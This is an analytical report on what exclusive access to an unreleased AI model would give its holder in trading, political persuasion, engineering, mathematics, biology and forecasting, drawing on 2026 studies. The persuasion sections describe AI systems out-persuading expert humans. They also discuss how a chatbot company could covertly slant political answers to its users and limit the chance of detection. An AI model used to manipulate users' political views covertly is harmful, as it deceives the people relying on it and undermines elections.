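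A release date is unusually good information for such a bet because it determines the outcome. Someone who knows that a 60-cent contract will pay $1 can make 40 cents on each one. But these markets are small, and a large order raises the price and attracts attention. Companies have also begun to clarify that their bans on trading with confidential information cover prediction markets.

Trading shares can earn more money, but less reliably, because investors may react to good technical news by selling. The Business Times reports that shares in Anthropic fell after one of its researchers announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The fall may have had other causes, but anyone who knew about the proof and bought shares beforehand would have lost money, at least at first.

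A new model can also lower the share prices of other companies. On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, fell 17 percent as investors worried that the Chinese company DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to build strong models. DeepSeek had released its R1 model a week earlier, so a trader could have profited without any secret information, though it would have been hard to predict how other investors would respond.

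### Situational Awareness

The hedge fund Situational Awareness made and lost billions on a strong view about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, named it after his June 2024 essay, which broadly predicted the industrial build-out that followed. He raised $100 million from investors, according to The Business Times, and bought shares in companies that would supply the build-out, such as memory-chip makers and data-centre owners.

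Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025) reports that the fund had reached $1.5 billion by October 2025. Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026) puts its 2026 peak at $45 billion. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports a gain of 439 percent in the first half of that year. That gain would turn $1.5 billion into only about $8 billion, so new investors or gains in late 2025 must account for much of the rest.

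In July 2026 the fund lost 67 percent as chip shares fell sharply. Investors had grown worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. Sen and Saini (2026) report that the fund was still up 80 percent for the year. By the end of September, $100 invested in January had become about $189, but $100 invested at the start of July had become $35.

Borrowing made the losses much worse. Roytburg, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. Aschenbrenner later told investors in a letter that, at the start of July, the fund held shares worth 1.6 times its own money and had bet an amount equal to its own money on other shares falling, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming*. These lower figures fit the outcome better. If the fund had borrowed three dollars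 for every dollar of its own, a 25 percent fall in its holdings would have wiped it out, and shares in two of its chip companies, SK Hynix and Kioxia, fell by 55 to 65 percent.

Timing may explain part of the difference, because a fund's positions grow relative to its own money as it loses. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own, holds $160 of shares and has bet $100 against others. If its holdings fall 25 percent and the shares it bet against do not move, it has $60 of its own, $120 of shares and the same $100 of bets. Its positions have gone from 2.6 to 3.7 times its own money without any new borrowing. To bring its holdings back to 1.6 times its own money, it has to sell $24 of shares at the lower price.

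Situational Awareness was caught in this kind of spiral. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and each sale to raise the money pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what it owned and bet that it would have to sell. Shares in several software companies it had bet against also rose, by as much as 50 percent. The fund eventually sold about $16 billion of shares to Citadel in one deal. Citadel paid more than 10 percent below the market price, according to Roytburg, so the discount alone cost the fund at least $1.6 billion. The fund had about $10 billion left, mostly in stakes in private companies such as Anthropic.

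The episode shows the limits of trading on a view about AI, not of trading by a private model, because Aschenbrenner had published his main idea before he raised the money and no public account suggests that an unreleased model chose his trades. But a developer who borrowed to trade on a private model's forecasts would face the same danger, since a correct forecast is of little use if lenders force a sale before it comes true.

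Jane Street, which had invested in Situational Awareness, lost about $15 billion in July, partly on that stake and partly on Asian shares. Doherty and colleagues report that it still made more than $40 billion in net trading revenue between January and mid-August. It handles thousands of trades within milliseconds, so its income depends much less on one big idea. A developer that wanted steady profits from a private model would probably have to build a similar business and compete with the firms that already have one.

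## What a private model adds in persuasion

AI models now persuade people in text conversations better than skilled humans do. Rivals can use public models that do this too, so this ability alone gives the holder of a private model no advantage. Experiments suggest that a private model would be only slightly more persuasive than a public one, and that audience size matters much more.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

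*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of 10 UK policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without knowing which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

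The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who researched their issues in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group and beat the debaters by 6.0 points. In the third, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

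The AI won mainly by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims seemed about equally persuasive.

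The models were commercial ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and any current model can write quickly. A campaign that replaces its canvassers with a public model therefore gets most of this advantage.

### Scale, training and prompts

In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured what makes one model more persuasive than another. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults, and separated the effect of scale, meaning the amount of computing used in a model's initial training, from the effects of later training and of the instructions in the prompt.

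On average, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.59 points of opinion change. A model trained with k times as much computing as its rival would therefore gain about

extra opinion change = 1.59 × log₁₀(k)

A private model with four times the compute of the best public one would gain about 1 point. The last column below uses the same formula to show how much extra compute would have the same effect as each of the other changes.

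| Change | Extra opinion change (points) | Equivalent increase in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing | 1.59 | 10 times |
| OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 | 160 times |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 | 29 times |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 | 2 times |

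A reward model is a second model that scores possible replies. Here it predicted which of at least 12 replies would change the person's mind most. Using it raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Training the reward model took 56,283 conversations. If each lasted nine minutes and participants were paid £12 an hour, the rate in the 2026 experiments, their conversation time would cost about £100,000, which a political party could afford. The main obstacle is getting the data, because the trainer needs to know how each conversation changed the participant's opinion. AISI, which supported both studies, does not share most of the 2026 transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

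A lead in general capability therefore gives only a small lead in persuasion, since rivals can make up the difference with cheaper methods. But the largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's own later training, which outsiders cannot inspect or copy directly. A company that discovered an unusually effective way to train models to persuade could have a real edge. That edge would be more like a single-domain secret than a benefit of having the most capable model.

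### Whether newer models change this

The 2025 results cover models only up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and computing is an imperfect measure of capability. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and concluded that gains in general capability had made models substantially more persuasive. Their chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had found older Claude models about as persuasive as campaign advertisements.

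Capability may not explain all of the gain, because two other things changed between the studies. The chatbots went from writing fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation to writing more than 600. The older prompts also relied on training materials for canvassers, an approach that did worse in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues than simply telling a model to be persuasive.

The ranking of the newer models also suggests that persuasiveness does not simply rise with general ability. By xAI's own figures, its Grok 4 scored roughly twice as high as an OpenAI model on a test of expert academic questions, yet it was the least persuasive of the four models in the second experiment. On the minimum wage, it moved support by 10.7 points, compared with 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.5 for GPT-5. The difference between Claude and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

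Prompts mattered more than the choice between Claude and GPT-5. Instructions to use facts raised Claude's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A developer could not assume that the best prompt for its old model would suit a new private one, and would have to test prompts on people again.

Changing people's minds is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. The holder of a private model who wanted signatures or donations would need to measure its effect on those directly.

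### From a conversation to an electorate

All these effects were measured in people who took part in a conversation, usually for pay. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get someone's attention. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, including the cost of getting that attention, persuading a voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They still judged ordinary campaigning much easier to expand, because few voters could be brought into conversations with a chatbot.

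Few voters replied to an AI assistant in a field case from April 2026. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used the assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 percent. Taylor won easily, but the reply count does not show whether the assistant changed any votes.

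The effect on an election can be estimated as

votes gained = P × e × d × s

where P is the number of people reached, e the share who engage, d the share of those whose choice changes, and s the share of the change that lasts until they vote.

For the text campaign, e can be Wisconsin's reply rate. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots and 8 percent were using them for information about the 2026 elections, so e for a chatbot company is about 16 percent of its users. Suppose a state has 5 million adults and one company's chatbot serves half of the state's chatbot users, or 1.25 million people.

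A reasonable guess for d is 2 percent. David Rand, one of the researchers who tested chatbots on supporters of the 2024 US presidential candidates, told Scientific American that the chatbots moved people by a couple of percentage points. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. The example uses 40 percent for s because between 36 and 42 percent of the opinion change in the 2025 Hackenburg study remained after a month.

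| | Text campaign | Large chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,100,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Share who engage | 0.9% | 16% |
| People in conversation | about 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Share whose choice changes | 2% | 2% |
| Share of the change that lasts | 40% | 40% |
| Votes gained | about 80 | 1,600 |

With the same model, the chatbot company gains 20 times as many votes as the text campaign. A tenfold increase in computing would add much less. It would add 1.59 points, or about 17 percent of the 9.4-point average effect in the 2025 study. The same proportional improvement would bring the text campaign about 14 more votes and the chatbot company about 270.

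The estimate is rough because a two-point move on a preference scale does not necessarily change two votes in 100, and a chatbot that hid its purpose might persuade fewer people than one that argued openly. But people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody knows whether the effects add up. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If only 14 percent of the change lasted, the chatbot company would gain 560 votes instead of 1,600.

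### What a chatbot company already owns

Besides a model, a persuader mainly needs an audience, a channel for reaching it and enough trust that people keep reading. Campaigns have to buy or build all of these. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a partner at the texting company Vector Political says the company sent 2.5 million messages this year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. A better model does not help with people who never reply.

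An AI company with a popular chatbot already has the channel and the audience. Its users start the conversations and trust it to some extent. According to Pew Research Center, 40 percent of the people who used chatbots for election information wanted suggestions about how to vote. They are only about 3 percent of all adults, but they are asking for advice of the kind campaigns pay to deliver.

The company can also change what the chatbot tells users. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes an audit in which Princeton researchers had volunteers in five states ask ChatGPT political questions from their own accounts. Before the November election, 78 percent of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information. About a week after the election, none did. ChatGPT also more often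 named a candidate who matched the user's priorities, in 34 of 616 answers compared with 2 of 576 before the election. The researchers had put the later questions in the past tense, which may explain some of the change, and nothing in the audit suggests that OpenAI was trying to influence the result.

Using a private model on this audience would make it less private, since millions of people would see its replies. The company could instead use the private model to train the public chatbot or to choose among its replies. But the reward-model results suggest that a much weaker model could do this nearly as well.

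A chatbot company may have more leverage as a supplier than as a persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a contest rely on the same few AI systems, their developers can tilt it by deciding which positions the models will argue for. They can do this even if everyone has equal access to the best model, so the leverage comes from controlling supply rather than from keeping a secret. If one developer refuses a campaign, the campaign can turn to another developer or to an open-weight model, which limits how much the first developer can demand.

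### The cost of being found out

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to do little to reduce its persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. Javaid reports that companies selling AI texting say their clients still prefer not to go public about using it, partly to protect their methods and partly because they do not know how voters will react. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a virtual assistant is writing.

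A chatbot company that secretly slants its political answers risks being discovered, because outsiders can look for a slant without access to the model. The Princeton researchers had two AI judges from different companies rate each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), and detected a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between answers that used ChatGPT's memory of the user and answers that did not. With about 600 independent answers in each of two groups, an auditor would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. A company could reduce the risk by slanting only some users' answers, but it would then persuade fewer people.

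Proving intent is harder. After the election, most candidates ChatGPT suggested were Democrats, but that could reflect the questions, the candidates or the training data. Ordinary mistakes also make deliberate ones easier to hide. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) cites a study in which 13.9 percent of chatbot answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. Claude did worst on these questions, though Anthropic replied that part of the testing may have bypassed its safeguards.

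Internal messages or a former employee could provide the missing proof of intent. In the example above, a company caught this way would have gained 1,600 votes in one state and risked the trust of 1.25 million users there. A campaign consultant with the same model would risk much less but also reach far fewer people.

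## What a private model adds in engineering and research

A private model can save an engineering or research team months of work, and occasionally finds a result nobody else has. But people can rarely use what it produces straight away. Software has to pass tests, experts have to check proofs, and a possible drug needs years of trials.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In the spring of 2026 its co-founder, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to Willison (2026), the translation began as an experiment with an early version of the model later released as Mythos and Fable. Sumner was therefore using a model that customers did not yet have.

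The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude in four groups of 16, and they translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Every change went through two reviews for mistakes. The result still would not compile into a working program, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 errors.

The whole port took 11 days and produced more than a million lines of Rust. *The Rustification of Bun* puts the cost at about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. It also quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year to do the job by hand, with no time to fix bugs or add features. If that team had five engineers who cost $200,000 each, Claude did the work for about a sixth of the money and in a thirty-third of the time. This comparison leaves out the pay of Sumner, who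 spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong.

Bun suited this method unusually well. It already had a test suite with a million checks that worked whatever language Bun was written in, so the agents could quickly find the errors in the new version. A new product has no such tests, because nobody has yet decided exactly what it should do.

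Even with the tests, Bun's ordinary users had to wait for the Rust version. Willison noted on 19 July that it was still available only through Bun's channel for early test versions, two months after the developers had numbered it 1.4.0. But he also found it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which was running on millions of devices. Anthropic could use the port sooner because it controlled Claude Code.

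### More code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured what happens when ordinary developers adopt AI tools. The study combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with data on their use of AI. It compared how much code developers produced before and after adopting a tool with the output of similar developers over the same period.

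Coding activity, measured in commits (saved batches of changes), rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line of code. The total increase reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside a developer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But Demirer and colleagues found that the 180 percent increase came with only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. Each release therefore took about twice as many commits as before.

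The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither is a good substitute for the other. If both start in equal amounts and have equal weight in the standard formula for combining two inputs with that elasticity, doubling AI effort raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26 percent.

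These figures also suggest that a lead of one generation of tools may be worth little. A developer with autonomous agents made about 17 percent more commits than one with interactive agents, and the gain in releases was probably smaller. The data predate Fable 5, and a much better model might take over some of the testing and planning that people still do. But Sumner, who had such a model, still spent most of his time supervising it.

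### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium product. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9 percent of the problems.

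Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after release and later revised 14 more. Those 17 are only 2 percent of the total, but that figure counts just the manuscripts in which someone had already found a fault.

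About 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more worried about the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors.

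Checking the rest by hand will be slow. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually need months or years to review a major result. If 58 percent of the 372 families each took one expert a month, the work would take that expert 18 years. Some of the writing also makes checking harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

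Because the model is private, outsiders also cannot check how it got the results. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's reply that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. A reader can still judge a proof without knowing how the model found it, so this doubt applies more to OpenAI's claims about the model than to the mathematics.

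### What a proof checker misses

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people have to make sure that the code and the paper prove the same thing. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to translate it into Lean and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University later found that the Lean code did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

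Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved 10 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions that other people had already published. The website that listed the problems as open had missed them.

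A new and correct proof may also have no practical use. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about puzzles in which someone has to set many true-or-false switches so that every condition on a list holds. Trying every setting of n switches takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a million billion for 50 switches. According to the hypothesis, even the best method takes time that grows exponentially with n.

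A faster method for such puzzles could be valuable in scheduling or chip design. But Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every setting only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ switches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI says it verified its own proof in Lean, but acknowledges in The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* that practical improvements will need significant further research. In early November, experts had not yet given their verdict on the refutation, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

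### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, and Anthropic narrowed them down to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles the bacterial system behind CRISPR, a widely used tool for editing genes.

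Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. But nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the enzyme was already known, so Anthropic's claim to novelty depends on the pattern beside it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group had not published, but had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. He told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that the group had shared key findings with Claude through this work, and that he was concerned Anthropic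 had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biologists could not see the transcripts, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

No public evidence shows that Anthropic used the Copenhagen group's work. Two groups searching the same kind of data could easily find the same pattern. But outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so Anthropic has no easy way to prove its denial. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem made a similar accusation against OpenAI, which OpenAI also denies.

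Such suspicion can drive away an AI company's customers. Researchers who believe that the company competes with them and can read their drafts have reason to keep their best ideas out of its chatbot or to use an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Why drugs, chips and weapons take longer

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where people can verify results relatively quickly, such as mathematics. An agent can learn of a mistake in a proof or program within minutes and try again, using some more computing. When it designs a drug, it has to wait for someone to make and test the drug.

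| Output | What a computer can check | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Each logical step, once it is in Lean | Experts judging its meaning and novelty |
| Ported software | Whether it passes the old version's tests | Supervision and trial use |
| Drug candidate | Its predicted fit to a target | Laboratory work, human trials, a regulator's approval |
| Chip design | Its simulated behaviour | Manufacture and tests of physical samples |
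| Weapon design | Its simulated performance | Prototypes, field trials, factories, a government order |

Speeding up only the desk work barely shortens the total time. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time for writing clinical study documents from more than 10 weeks to 10 minutes. Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, so saving 10 weeks shortens it by less than 2 percent.

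A better model could save more by choosing better candidates. If each round of experiments takes c months and has a probability p of success, then on average

time to success = c / p

If each round of experiments takes three months and has a 10 percent chance of success, a laboratory needs 30 months on average to succeed. If a model raises that chance to 25 percent, the average falls to 12 months, even though each experiment takes as long as before.

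There is some evidence that models can do this in early drug research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets in tests by two outside laboratories. The figures are Anthropic's own, and a protein that binds to its target may still be useless or harmful as a medicine. Anthropic also did not use its most capable model, so the result is little evidence of what a private model would add.

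Weapons depend even more on factories. Britain had a working magnetron in 1940 but needed American industry to make enough magnetrons. A private model could have improved the design, but Britain would still have needed American factories.

### AI research inside an AI company

An AI company can use a private model to improve its own code, and it has the computers to test the changes. Anthropic reports that Claude can speed up the code used to train AI models. An engineer can easily check the speedup by timing the old and new versions.

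Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. However, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

Both findings can be true. If the index measured working time, and Claude finished its 26 percent instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, Anthropic would work only about 35 percent faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead. Anthropic made all of these measurements itself and used its own models to produce the index's ratings. Its finding of no doubling is somewhat more credible because the company has a commercial interest in impressive figures.

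In an independent test, AI agents were better at engineering than at research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and internal models may do better, but the test shows why research may not speed up as much as a large share of AI-written code would suggest.

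### What an exclusive holder gains

In software, the holder gains speed and lower costs, but less of either than the Bun figures suggest. By 9 May, Sumner was already promising an account of the port, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. A rival with a similar program and equally good tests could have waited for the release and finished a month or two after him. Anthropic reports that individual developers at the company later ported 10 more packages in a month using Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, models that customers could also use. Porting with the model saved about a year of work by hand, but exclusive access accounted for only a month or two of that saving.

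In mathematics, the holder can gain a result that nobody else has, and it may cost very little. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as saying that an internal version of Astra solved 10 open problems with about $2,000 worth of tokens. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company tests its models on open research problems during development, so some discoveries are a by-product of testing.

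But a theorem brings in little money, and the holder has to show the proof to get credit for it. OpenAI also says that its model proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and outsiders have good reason to doubt the claim until they can read it. Waiting also creates the risk that a rival may publish first. When OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Anthropic announced one on the same day.

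In biology, a short lead could be worth much more. If a private model finds a useful molecule a few months before anyone else, its holder may be able to patent it. A patent typically lasts 20 years from filing, so it would still apply long after rivals have an equally good model. The holder would still need a laboratory and years of trials, or a drug company willing to buy the rights. Anthropic's enzyme system is far from that stage, and the Copenhagen group already knew about it. But shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement, so someone who knew of it in advance could have profited before anyone knew what the enzyme did.

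In AI research, a private model mainly gives its holder speed. An AI company can use the resulting improvements itself without publishing them or finding a customer, and a better model could extend its lead in every arena. But rival developers have internal models too, so the company's edge is only the difference between its speed-up and theirs.

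## What a private model adds in strategy

Strategy means choosing goals and moves when the result depends partly on what others do. Researchers can test four parts of it separately: forecasting events, choosing among plans, negotiating, and adjusting when opponents respond. AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people, but anyone can buy their forecasts. Evidence on the other three parts is thinner and comes mostly from games.

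### AI against expert forecasters

People and AI systems on the website Metaculus assign probabilities to future events and earn points for accuracy. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development.

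Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AIs held 5 of the top 10 places in a forecasting Cup, including first, while the contest was still under way. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring. The article compares such results to exhibition matches. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot.

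Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which a team of 10 professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the 10 best bots answer the same questions. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

score = 100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the Pros gave it. If the bots said 66 percent and the Pros 60 percent, the bots score 9.5.

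| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome 18 percent less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was under 1 percent, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) found far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot that season, down from nine in the spring.

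The formula also shows why luck matters so much with only fifty questions. If an unlikely event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 2 percent chance scores 161 points less than one who gave it 10 percent. The Cup uses a related score, so one such surprise could change the ranking.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the old baseline is a problem.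 The Metaculus results are stronger evidence of near-parity because the Pros answered the same new questions as the bots.

Some of the institute's questions come from prediction markets, and the AI systems could see the market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters and found none that beat this price after allowing for the number of tests. Any rival can read a public price for free, so a forecast that only matches it gives no advantage. Some prices can be beaten, since one developer used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but this was among the best returns in the site's history.

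### What a better model adds to a forecast

According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), frontier models improve at forecasting by about 0.9 points per question each month. A private model six months ahead of public ones would therefore score about 5.4 points higher per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the true outcome a probability of 63 percent instead of 60.

A rival could close this gap with better software. The best bots use programs that search for news, run several models and combine their answers, which added between 5 and 11 points per question in late 2025. The holder of a private model can build such a program too, and would be ahead again if the gains from the model and the program are additive. But a single developer can also build a good one. Jeffrey Liang, who won the summer Cup, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars, and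 beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

Start-ups already sell AI forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy them, and that one start-up, Mantic, supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's AI produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. A private model's forecasts would have to be far better than these to give its holder much leverage.

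AI companies would especially like to forecast AI progress, which forecasters do badly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, that year. In September, OpenAI said it had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. An employee who had seen the model's results could have made a better forecast without AI help, but that advantage would have come from secret information rather than a secret capability.

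### From a forecast to a plan

A manager choosing between plans needs to know how each would change the outcome. Telling the Future, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, argues that decision makers find the probability of a single event hard to use. They also need to know why the event is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

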